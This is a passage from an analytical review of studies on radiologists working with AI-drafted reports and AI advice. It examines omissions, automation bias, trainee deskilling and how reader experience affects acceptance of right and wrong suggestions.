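For example, an AI might fill in a form with 100 entries and get 85 right. A reader then changes 12 entries, correcting four of the AI's mistakes but replacing eight right answers with wrong ones, which leaves 81 right. This reader has under-used the AI, because they rejected more good suggestions than bad ones.

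Khoobi and colleagues gave the readers reason to be wary by telling them before the experiment that the model was a work in progress and could make mistakes. If a hospital introduced a product as approved and well tested, readers would probably reject fewer of its suggestions, both right and wrong.

Part of the gap may come from differences in grading rather than missed findings. The model was trained on more than 120,000 X-rays that radiologists at the same hospital had graded on the same scale, so its grades reflected how that hospital distinguishes mild from moderate fluid. A novice who changed "moderate" to "mild" would lose accuracy while still reporting the fluid.

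Readers who under-use the AI on average can still rely on it too much for particular entries. A reader might reject the AI's correct "mild congestion" because it looks doubtful, then accept its wrong "none" for fluid because nothing on the form draws attention to it. The novices still missed 36 findings with the AI's help, but the published counts do not separate the findings the AI also missed from those it reported and the reader removed.

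### Feedback on residents' own reports

AI can also help trainees after they have written a report. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, residents' drafts of breast imaging reports from New York University, each paired with the senior radiologist's final version. They asked the model to find the differences that mattered and explain them to the resident.

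The researchers first had GPT-4o summarise the differences in 5,000 pairs and then list the most common errors. It estimated unclear descriptions at 35%, inconsistent terminology at 32% and omitted key findings at 28%. These figures are rough because the model based them on its own summaries and nobody checked them against the images. They fit with the CT reports from Harborview, where most of the seniors' edits added something the trainee had left out.

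Four senior radiologists, four residents and GPT-4o then examined another 100 pairs, deciding for each whether the resident had omitted or added a significant finding. The model agreed with the majority of the seniors 90.5% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 78.3%, on whether the resident had used descriptive terms properly, but the radiologists also disagreed more among themselves on that question. Residents rated the model's feedback on missing or added findings as helpful in 89.75% of cases, and seniors in 87.75%.

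Language models did poorly when Fox and colleagues asked them to spot omissions in consultation notes. Comparing a resident's draft with the senior's report is easier, because the report contains the missing finding and the model only has to detect that the draft omits it. Because the feedback relies on the senior's report, it can't teach the resident about a finding that the senior also missed.

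Verdone and colleagues measured whether radiologists found the feedback accurate and helpful. They did not track whether the residents later missed fewer findings, and they call for randomised trials to test that.

### Whether drafts weaken a trainee's own search

Radiologists learn where to look by searching thousands of images and finding out what they missed. The argument against giving trainees AI drafts is that a draft removes the search. *Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift*, a summary of a 2026 article by Wu, Gaube, Colak and Patlas, distinguishes deskilling, in which experienced radiologists lose skills through lack of use, from "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire them. Trainees also have less experience to help them challenge the AI's mistakes, and may learn those mistakes as facts.

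Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* (2026) feared that residents with constant AI support would not develop basic diagnostic intuition. However, they mostly described this as a future problem rather than something they had already seen.

One argument for using AI in training is that it can give residents more feedback than a busy senior can. Software can point out a missed finding while the resident still remembers the image, and over several months it can show that the resident keeps overlooking findings such as small effusions. The AI's errors can also be used for teaching. ACR's *AI Powered Learning for Smarter Radiology Education* suggests showing residents scans that the software flagged for bleeding and asking them whether they agree and why.

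The objection applies to trainees who see the AI's answer before searching the image themselves, and the reply to those who see it afterwards, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues accept both and advise junior trainees to make their own assessment first where possible, then use the AI as a second reader.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, only one study had measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. In that study, nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI before their centres introduced detection software. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of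 the fall. It also studied specialists who already had the skill and used software that marks spots on a screen, whereas trainees who start from an AI draft are still learning and are given a written report.

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomised their participants, who were beginners. In the first experiment, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten lung CT cases, then judged whether 30 further scans showed cancer. Some had AI help in the workshop, some during the test, some in both and some in neither. The AI outlined the nodule, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. It judged 25 of the 30 test scans correctly.

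| AI help | Accuracy in the test | Cancers missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 21 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 25 |
| Test only | 75.5% | 29 |
| Workshop and test | 81.3% | 17 |

Trainees who had AI help only in the workshop did better in the unaided test than those who never had it, which supports the view that AI can teach. But their advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. They missed slightly more cancers than the group without AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

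Trainees who had AI help only during the test were more accurate than the unaided group but missed more cancers, and here the difference in missed cancers was too large to attribute to chance. Accuracy alone would have made the AI look like a success. Trainees who had also learned with the AI beforehand did not have this problem. They followed its correct advice more often than those who first used it in the test, so some practice with a system may protect beginners from misusing it.

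In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had AI help for only the first 15 of 30 test scans. On the last 15, that group did better than trainees who had worked without AI throughout. That is the opposite of deskilling, but an experiment with 30 scans can't show what happens to a resident who starts from drafts every day for four years. The task, classifying scans as cancer or not, was also much narrower than searching a whole image and writing a report.

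Other training studies are small or hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes one in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Average scores were 52 for those who learned with computer assistance, 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), trainees and junior radiologists went through four rounds of training and examination in prenatal ultrasound. Every round included the same 200 cases, which makes it harder to separate skill from memory. On those cases, one AI-trained group detected 68–72% of clefts, compared with 55–63% in the matching group without AI.

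None of these studies followed trainees who wrote reports from AI drafts and later tested them without drafts, so neither the fear of never-skilling nor the hope of better feedback has been tested over the long term in report writing. A hospital could run a simple test by assigning some residents to open the draft first and others to write down their own findings before opening it, then giving both groups the same unaided examination every six months. Residents who wrote their own findings first would probably lose much of the 27 seconds that drafts saved in the Wuhan trial, because they would search the images themselves and then check the draft as well.

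## CT drafts, and whether readers notice what is missing

The residents in Wuhan and Aachen reported chest X-rays, which usually consist of one or two images. A CT scan can contain hundreds, so the reader has far more to search, and a finding missing from the draft may be visible on only a few of them.

The reader studies of CT drafts are small. None of the three described here reports how often readers added a finding that the draft had omitted. Other researchers have tested whether clinicians notice gaps in a text, but the evidence of those gaps was mostly in the text itself, not on a scan.

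### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to control which errors a CT draft contained. One board-certified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans from a public collection. Each reader reported every scan once, about half from a draft and half from a template filled with statements of normal findings.

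GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the drafts by adding the findings from each scan's original report to the normal template. No AI system looked at the scans. For half of the cases, the researchers had GPT-4 introduce one to three errors, including false findings and omissions. The other drafts contained everything the original radiologist had reported, which made them more complete than the drafts real models usually produce.

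The median time per report fell by 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. Much of this came from one reader, whose mean time dropped from 717 seconds to 398. Another reader's mean fell from 361 to 322, and the third's rose from 947 to 1,015, so the average for these two rose slightly. Acosta and colleagues don't say which times belong to the residents, so the residents' times can't be compared with the senior reader's.

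An experienced radiologist then reviewed the signed reports for clinically significant errors. Reports that began as drafts averaged 0.27 errors and those that began as templates averaged 0.38, which works out to 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant.

The paper counts all of these errors together, whether GPT-4 or the reader introduced them, and doesn't separate omissions from false findings. It also doesn't report how many planted omissions remained in the signed reports, the number most relevant to Reader B.

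### What eight errors against eleven can show

Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts may save time "without compromising diagnostic accuracy, even in the presence of AI errors", but the counts are too small to establish that accuracy is unaffected.

A non-significant result means chance could have produced the difference, and with only 19 errors in total, even quite a large difference could be due to chance. If the errors occurred independently, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two error rates runs from about 0.28 to 1.75, so the pilot is compatible both with drafts that prevent 72% of significant errors and with drafts that cause 75% more. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because only three people wrote the reports and the errors fell in a minority of those reports.

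To show that drafts are safe, researchers would have to choose the largest increase in errors they could tolerate, then collect enough reports to rule it out. If they chose an increase of a quarter, from 0.38 errors per report to about 0.47, they would need roughly 740 reports in each group, about 25 times as many as the pilot had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

More scans wouldn't make up for having so few readers. If one radiologist in four becomes careless when given a draft, a group of three will include none of them 42% of the time. The pilot's readers differed a good deal even in whether drafts made them faster, and they may have differed as much in how closely they checked the drafts.

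The sample of planted omissions is smaller still, because the readers worked from about 15 flawed drafts and only some of the errors in them were omissions. If there were ten omissions and the readers restored every one, the true share that readers like these overlook could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Those omissions may also have been easier to notice than real ones. GPT-4 worked only from the text, so it could drop an obvious effusion as readily as a faint nodule. A model that works from images is more likely to miss the nodule, and Flamingo-CXR's errors did tend to occur on the same X-rays as the radiologists' errors.

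Acosta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for a larger trial with real drafts. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software, and one of the four co-founded it.

### Highlighting the abnormal text

The pilot's software highlighted every statement of an abnormality in the draft, right or wrong, which drew the reader's attention to false findings and away from omissions. If GPT-4 had invented a mass, the reader saw the sentence at once, could check that part of the scan and delete it. But when GPT-4 missed a mass, the draft presumably kept the template's line, "No consolidation or mass", without a highlight.

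The highlights also appear to show where the template needed changing, so a reader could easily take the remaining lines as already checked.

Highlighting could help, since readers who can spot the abnormal statements immediately will have more time left for the scan. But they may not spend that time on the scan. The Aachen result is discouraging, because readers' gaze gathered on the areas that the form asked about. Acosta and colleagues did not test a version of the draft without highlights, so the harm from highlighting is inferred from how the display works and was not measured.

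Drafting software could instead highlight the negative findings with the lowest model confidence. If the model estimated a 30% chance of a mass, the draft would still read "no mass", but the highlight would prompt the reader to check. This wouldn't help with a mass that the model didn't detect at all.

Language models have a similar difficulty with missing text. Fox and colleagues describe AbsenceBench, an experiment in which models detected deletions much better once the researchers put a placeholder in each gap. A blank field on a form may help people in the same way, and the novices in Aachen did report more findings when they had such a form. But a form only has fields for the findings its designers thought of, and nobody can put a placeholder in a draft for a missed finding without already knowing what was missed.

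### Abdominal CT with drafts from real software

a2z Radiology AI tested its own report-drafting software in a study presented to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine in 2025. In *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues describe a system trained on more than 280,000 examinations. It checks the images for 63 findings and enters text about them into a structured template.

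Seven radiologists each read 50 scans of the abdomen and pelvis, switching between drafts and unaided reporting every five scans. Each reader's starting method was chosen at random, which is a better design than in Hong's first study, where everyone began unaided. Every scan showed at least one of 16 acute conditions.

With drafts, the readers omitted 14% of the acute findings that the study counted as present, compared with 37% without drafts. They agreed with the study on 98% of absent findings with drafts and 97% without, so they weren't simply calling more scans abnormal. They also felt more confident with drafts and found the work less demanding.

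The reference standard came from the readers themselves rather than an independent source, so this result does not establish a large improvement. A finding counted as present if the consensus of the other six readers' reports included it, and some of those six had usually worked from the same draft.

Suppose four radiologists report a scan from a draft that omits an inflamed appendix, and three report it without a draft. The four miss the inflammation and the three find it. If the study scores each radiologist against the majority vote of the other six, each of the three is outvoted four to two, and their correct report counts as a false finding.

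The reverse happens if the draft includes a finding that isn't there and the four accept it. The three unaided readers then each appear to have missed it. In both cases, the unaided readers are marked down for disagreeing with the draft.

Shared text could therefore explain part of the 23-point gap, although accurate drafts would also produce a gap. Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared the percentages using a significance test that treats every judgement as independent, even though the same seven people made all of them on the same 50 scans.

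The study also scored readers only on conditions that the software was designed to find. Anything outside its list of 63 findings would be missing from every draft, and a reader who overlooked it as a result would not get a lower score.

### NV-Reason-CT

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model from the chip company NVIDIA and several research institutions. The model drafts reports on chest and abdominal CT and writes out its reasoning. Many earlier models gave the language model only selected slices or a compressed summary of the scan. NV-Reason-CT gives the language model the full output of its image encoder, along with the three-dimensional position of each piece.

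Before the language model drafts a report, software crops a cube from the CT scan of the chest or abdomen, and the model can't report anything outside it. In the chest example, the cube is 384 millimetres along each side. A radiologist who scrolls through the full scan may not realise that the draft covers only part of it.

The drafts also leave out many abnormalities within the crop. The developers tested the model on 3,630 chest CTs from a collection they hadn't used in training. The reports mentioned 49% of the abnormalities in the collection's labels, averaged over 16 kinds of abnormality. The researchers used a program to extract findings from the report text, and it cut off 288 long reports. When they used the model's own closing list of findings instead, the figure was 55%, so the program accounts for some of the apparent omissions.

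On scans from the National Institutes of Health, the model answered questions about one finding at a time. For clots in the lung's arteries, it had an F1 score of 0.28 on 43 positive and 43 negative cases, which implies that it missed at least 29 of the 43 positive cases.

In the reader study, two radiologists with more than ten years' experience each interpreted ten scans without AI. After a short distraction, they reviewed each scan again with the model's reasoning and a draft they could edit. Their average reported time fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that remembering the scans and always reading without AI first may have influenced the benefits.

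The radiologists also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The lowest average, 2.60, was for the statement that the AI had identified a relevant finding they initially missed. They attributed the low rating to their careful first reading and reported that they hadn't missed anything.

The published numbers don't quite fit that account. Twenty ratings with a mean of 2.60 and a standard deviation of 1.23 must include at least two ratings of 4 or 5, so on at least two readings a radiologist agreed that the draft had added something.

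None of the published statements that the radiologists rated covered whether the draft had left anything out. Their ratings averaged 4.75 both for describing key observations correctly and for making no unsupported claims. A draft that correctly described only three of six findings could get full marks on both.

They also gave 4.95 to the statement that the AI had not biased them toward incorrect conclusions. This is weak evidence, because a reader who has accepted an omission doesn't know that anything is missing.

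In all 20 ratings, the two radiologists strongly agreed that they would re-examine a scan if the AI disagreed with them. When a draft omits a finding, though, a reader can notice the disagreement only if they have already found it themselves. These two radiologists had always searched the scan before seeing the draft, as Reader A did, whereas Reader B would not have noticed a disagreement.

### What the AI-REPORT trial will measure

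Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* (2026) sets out the registered plan for a larger trial that may answer some of these questions. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai leads the trial, and its partners include the company United Imaging Intelligence. Participating radiologists must have at least three years' experience in chest imaging after certification, so the trial won't show how less experienced radiologists respond.

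In the study's first phase, each radiologist reports the same set of old scans twice, once from an AI draft and once without one, in random order and with a gap between the two readings. In the second phase, radiologists use drafts for new patients in routine practice. The registration gives 31 December 2026 as the expected date for the main data.

The trial has two primary outcomes. For the first, independent clinicians will compare unedited AI drafts, reports by radiologists alone and co-authored reports, without knowing which is which. A report gets one point for being judged better than another and half a point for a tie. For the second, clinicians will grade the radiologists' edits from 1, for minimal changes, to 5, for corrections that prevented wrong or delayed treatment. The trial's summary also mentions time saved, but neither primary outcome counts omissions.

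The grading of edits can't register an omission that the radiologist also overlooked, so a low average could mean accurate drafts or inattentive readers.

The researchers could get better evidence from the first phase by looking for findings that a radiologist reported without the draft but left out with it, then having experts check those findings on the scan. A vote on which report is better won't identify these omissions, particularly if clinicians prefer a clearly written report that omits a finding to a clumsy one that includes it.

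The same team registered a companion study of routine practice before and after the drafts are introduced. It will measure reading time, quality out of ten and how heavily radiologists edit. According to Syfrah (2026), the study excludes scans with unusable drafts, including drafts based on "critically flawed image analysis". Depending on how strictly the researchers apply that rule, this could remove some of the worst omissions from the results.

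### Proofreading reports with planted errors

Researchers have learned more about how well radiologists find errors in text. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 reports and mixed them with 100 reports without planted errors. The errors included omissions, wrongly inserted words, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Two senior radiologists, two attending physicians (qualified specialists) and two residents looked for the errors.

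Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran a similar test with Chinese emergency reports. Twelve radiologists, four at each level, each checked 100 reports, half of which contained errors. Of the 64 errors, 12 were omissions. The table combines the readers at each level.

| Readers | Gertz and colleagues, all errors caught | Shen and colleagues, all errors caught | Shen and colleagues, omissions caught |
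|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 89% | 81% | 75% |
| Attendings | 80% | 68% | 67% |
| Residents | 80% | 45% | 44% |

Individual radiologists in the Chinese study caught between 5 and 11 of the 12 omissions, or 42% to 92%. Every attending caught more than every resident; the best resident caught six and the worst attending seven. The abstract lists 25% for one resident, which conflicts with the paper's table.

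Omissions were barely harder to catch than other errors for the residents and attendings, and only a little harder for the seniors. The residents did worst on a mixed category that included wrong dates and measurement units, catching 11 of 48, so their problem seems to have been proofreading in general.

Residents and attendings did equally well in Gertz and colleagues' test, so the evidence that experience helps is less consistent than the Chinese results suggest. The tests differed in language, hospitals and the errors planted, and each had only a few readers at each level of experience. Shen and colleagues cite a study of head CT reports in which human readers caught only 33% to 69% of factual errors.

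Radiologists don't always agree on whether a flagged error is real. In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, two radiologists reviewed 200 chest reports that language models had flagged. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, but only one did in another 64.

### A missing word and a missing finding

In these tests, "omission" usually means an error that a careful reader can detect without the images. Shen and colleagues give the example of a report that says "fracture" where it should say "no fracture". In another example, the findings describe thickened, fluid-filled sinuses but the impression says "Normal study", so a reader can detect the error by comparing the two sections.

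Reader B's nodule would leave no such clue, because the only evidence of it is on the X-ray.

| | Missing word | Missing finding |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The findings mention a nodule but the impression doesn't | Neither section mentions a visible nodule |
| Where the evidence is | In the report | On the images |
| What the reader has to do | Compare one part of the text with another | Search the images for something that the text doesn't mention |

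The proofreading percentages therefore can't be used in the formula for a co-authored report's omission rate, which requires the share of missing findings that readers overlook. They don't set an upper or lower limit on that share either. A radiologist who sees a large collection of fluid on a scan will probably notice that the draft reports none, but might read past a missing "no" several times. A faint nodule left out of the draft could easily be harder to notice than the missing "no".

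Omissions still matter in a co-authored report. If a radiologist adds a nodule to the findings but forgets to add it to the impression, the two sections contradict each other, and the referring doctor may read only the impression. Shen and colleagues had a language model check 800 real emergency reports. Radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of them, and the most common type was omissions, of which there were 56.

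Software can take over some of this checking, though results vary. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors Gertz and colleagues planted, about as many as the radiologists did. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) report that two other models, with no worked examples in their instructions, failed.

Images can add information that the text lacks. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a tool for left–right errors that scored 97.4% using text alone and 98.3% when it also used the images. The gain is small, perhaps because a report often gives the correct side elsewhere.

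### Drafts that doctors edit and send

The proofreaders knew they were looking for errors, and half of their reports contained one, whereas a radiologist working from a draft is trying to finish a report. The closest test of clinicians using drafts this way comes from primary care, where Biro and colleagues (2025) studied AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

In the experiment described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits had removed the errors before the replies were ready to send.

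According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. The resulting success rate of 25% to 35% is well below the 80% that even the residents achieved in Gertz and colleagues' proofreading test.

Several differences could explain the gap. The physicians were answering patients rather than looking for errors, and most of their drafts were sound, so they had less reason to be suspicious. Their drafts also contained clinical mistakes instead of misspellings and swapped words. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but the first two apply equally to a radiologist working through a queue of CT drafts. Proofreading scores probably overstate how carefully people check drafts during ordinary work.

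Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's study caught a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of objective errors. Language models did much worse on omissions. But there were only four flawed drafts, so one unusually obvious mistake could have changed the comparison.

If drafts contain more omissions than errors of the other type, more omissions would remain even if readers caught both types at the same rate. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written consultation notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

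One response is to check separately for what a draft wrongly includes and what it leaves out. According to Fox and colleagues, CARE, a 2026 system by Bedi and colleagues, does this for clinical text. For a CT draft, the check for omissions would need another reading of the images, by software or by a radiologist who hasn't seen the draft.

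## Right and wrong AI advice given to readers of different experience

A senior radiologist could do better than a junior with the same AI draft because the senior omits fewer findings to begin with, accepts the AI's advice more readily when it is right, or resists it better when it is wrong. An overall accuracy score does not separate these explanations, and neither do many claims about who benefits from AI.

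Most of the tools in the studies below gave readers a category, a score or a diagnosis instead of a full draft, so the results apply only partly to radiologists who edit AI-drafted reports.

### Wrong grades for mammograms

Some of the clearest evidence on wrong advice comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 means normal and 5 means highly suggestive of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

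| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, the very experienced readers gave the right grade five or six times on average, and the inexperienced readers two or three times. Experience seems to have helped, but even the very experienced readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

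Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment included no readings without AI, so it can't show which readers would have made more mistakes alone. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. The suggestions may have raised the inexperienced readers' accuracy to that of the others, or those mammograms may have been easy for everyone. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest, in which case the advice caused only part of the drop in accuracy.

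Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Experience may not protect readers equally well against grades that are too high, which resemble false findings, and grades that are too low, which are closer to omissions.

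### Years of experience and the benefit from AI

In a much larger experiment from 2024, experience poorly predicted which radiologists benefited from AI. The 140 participants estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The researchers measured each estimate's error as its distance from a reference probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on these averages ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3.

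The researchers tried to predict each radiologist's gain from whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in the chest, and had used AI tools before. The group with the higher predicted gain improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have split the radiologists into a half that improved by 0.47 points and a half that got worse by 0.36. Radiologists therefore differed in how much they gained, but their experience could not explain the differences.

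Readers' accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they improved with it. Weaker readers appeared to gain most when the researchers measured unaided accuracy and improvement on the same X-rays, but this link was no longer distinguishable from chance when they used separate X-rays for each.

The false link comes from regression to the mean. Two radiologists who each miss 20 findings per hundred in the long run might, by luck, miss 26 and 14 in the first session. If both are given a useless draft in the second session, each will probably miss about 20, and the draft will seem to have helped the first reader and harmed the second. The same effect may explain part of the sharp fall in omissions with drafts for the weakest reader in Hong's first study, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

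These findings are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because the 2024 experiment measured the net effect of all the AI's predictions, right and wrong. A senior radiologist who mostly ignores the AI avoids its mistakes but also misses its corrections, and the two effects can cancel out. The AI's accuracy predicted its benefit better than the reader's experience did, with radiologists gaining more on cases where the AI's error was smaller.

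Doctors outside radiology may gain more from AI advice than radiologists do. In another older experiment, which Morton describes in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly better after AI advice with marks on the image. Radiologists felt more confident, but their slight improvement could be due to chance. The gap in training between an emergency doctor and a radiologist is much wider than that between a resident and a specialist, so this result doesn't show that years of experience predict how AI advice affects radiologists.

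### Diagnoses with persuasive explanations

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment that, unlike those two, varied how well the AI's advice was justified. Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published it in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans, with help from language models that suggested a diagnosis and explained it.

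GPT-5, given the patient's details and a radiologist's description of the images, was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o, given the same details and the images themselves, was right in 27%.

Readers with more expertise had about twice the odds of using the advice well (odds ratio 2.06), which presumably means accepting it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, greater expertise reduced the odds of accepting it by almost half (0.54), and greater self-confidence reduced them by a fifth (0.80).

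A good explanation raised the odds of readers accepting a wrong suggestion by 71%. In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall, and the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its explanation scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Good explanations helped when the model was right. In the case of a man with diabetes and a fungal lung infection, three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's answer.

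These effects can be roughly compared using an invented figure. If a less expert reader accepts 40% of wrong suggestions, and each odds ratio applies to one step on its scale, one step more expertise would lower acceptance to 26%, and an explanation one step better would raise it from 40% to 53%. Both changes together would give 38%, so a better explanation of a wrong suggestion can undo most of the protection that expertise gives.

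The model's confidence was the factor most strongly linked to good use of its advice (3.82), though the link was weaker for experts. This doesn't show that confidence made readers accept more suggestions. If a model is usually more confident when it is right, readers can use its confidence to decide which suggestions to accept, but a confident mistake would still mislead them. RSNA reports that Dratsch had proposed showing the probability of each AI output to reduce over-reliance, and Song's result gives that idea some support. Drafts normally don't show the model's confidence, so "lungs clear" reads the same whether the model was nearly certain or nearly undecided.

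Song and colleagues argue that expert descriptions guide a model's reasoning. That may be true, but the two setups differed in both the model and the input, so nobody can tell how much of the 49-point gap came from the descriptions. The descriptions also removed most of the risk of an omission, because a radiologist had already found and described the abnormality before GPT-5 began.

### Changed answers on brain MRI

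Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, also started from written findings. Three juniors (two to four years' experience) and three seniors (nine to twelve years) each diagnosed 500 cases from the text alone. Six weeks later they diagnosed the same cases with suggestions and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open large language model. The model gave one diagnosis for straightforward cases and three possibilities for difficult ones.

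The share of patients with a fully correct set of diagnoses rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and juniors improved the most. One junior with two years' experience mistook a brain abscess for a tumour when working alone, then corrected the diagnosis after reading the model's reasoning.

Juniors changed their diagnosis in 150 of the 500 cases and seniors in 106. The paper gives an overall figure of 128, the average of the two, of which 104 were correct and 24 harmful. Most changes were correct in both groups, but the text doesn't give the number of harmful changes for each group. If the harmful share was the same in both, juniors made about 28 harmful changes and seniors about 20.

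Juniors may have changed more answers because they were more willing to accept advice, or because more of their initial answers were wrong. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't measure resistance to wrong advice, which depends on how often the AI was wrong about a case that the reader had got right alone. If that happened 100 times, 24 harmful changes would mean that readers usually resisted, but if it happened 30 times, the same 24 changes would mean that they usually gave in.

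Some of the 24 may have been unrelated to the AI, because radiologists who diagnose the same difficult case twice, six weeks apart, sometimes reach a different diagnosis the second time. A third session without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Juniors did not improve on subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. In several of these cases the model had confused it with a subdural haematoma, a collection of blood beneath the brain's outer lining. Wang and colleagues suggest that the juniors relied too heavily on the model and repeated its errors. This is plausible and fits what Dratsch and colleagues found, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the juniors' errors matched the model's.

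Wang and colleagues also claim that juniors can usually find and describe a lesion, and that seniors are mainly better at working out what it is. If they are right, juniors need more help with the impression than with the search. The seniors' edits at Harborview suggest the opposite, because they mostly added something missing. The MRI experiment can't show which is right because every reader received the same completed findings.

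In ordinary use, a tool of this kind depends on the findings its user writes. AuntMinnie reports on an experiment in which four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four neurology or neurosurgery residents described 40 brain MRI scans. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on each reader's description. It was more accurate when the description was better, so such a tool may well give its best advice to the people who need it least. An AI draft made from the images doesn't have this problem, because it is the same for every reader.

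### Flagged and missed cancers in Singapore

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested FxMammo, software that analyses mammogram images, colours suspicious areas and gives each a risk score. In Singapore, nine junior residents, four senior residents and four consultants (qualified specialists) read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them first without the software, then again with it after a month's break.

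The researchers published how often readers and software disagreed and who was right. Those counts allow a closer look at wrong advice, once it is clear how many cancers the software missed. Call that number *m*. The four consultants together made 1,000 readings of women with cancer, of which 4*m* involved a cancer the software had missed. They caught 66 of those and failed to report 157 cancers that it had flagged. Their number of correct readings was therefore:

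1,000 − 4*m* − 157 + 66 = 909 − 4*m*

With AI, their sensitivity was 70.5%, or 705 correct readings, so *m* is 51. The figures for both groups of residents also give 51, but only with their second-session sensitivities, so the counts must come from that session. A similar calculation shows that the software raised false alarms for 23 of the 250 women without cancer.

| | Junior residents | Senior residents | Consultants |
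|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed per 100, alone | 43 | 45 | 32 |
| Cancers missed per 100, with AI | 38 | 36 | 30 |
| Of the cancers the AI flagged, share the readers reported | 72% | 73% | 80% |
| Of the cancers the AI missed, share the readers caught | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| Of the AI's false alarms, share the readers rejected | 87% | 89% | 86% |

The residents started with more omissions and improved more. The consultants' small improvement could be due to chance. Regression to the mean, which Goh and colleagues suggest as an explanation, seems wrong here because they grouped readers by stage of training, not by first-session scores, so an unlucky first session would not have put anyone in the weaker group. Practice is a more serious concern because everyone read alone first.

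All three groups under-used correct advice. Residents left more than a quarter of the flagged cancers unreported, and consultants left a fifth. In each group, the software had flagged over half of the cancers that readers still missed with AI. Consultants reported a larger share of the flagged cancers, but this doesn't prove that they were more willing to follow the advice, since they would have found many of those cancers without help.

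Readers at every level of experience rejected nearly nine in ten of the software's false alarms but caught at most a third of the cancers it missed. As with highlighting in CT drafts, a false alarm shows readers where to look, but nothing directs them to a cancer the software missed. Those cancers were probably also harder to see.

Consultants caught 1.5 times the proportion of these AI-missed cancers that junior residents did. Consultants may have been less swayed by a reassuring AI result, or simply better at spotting cancer, as they were in the first session. The researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how many of the 51 cancers each group had caught without the AI. They haven't published that comparison, though they plan to study the disagreements further. The software also offered several cut-offs, so readers may have seen a raised score for some of the cancers counted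 as missed here.

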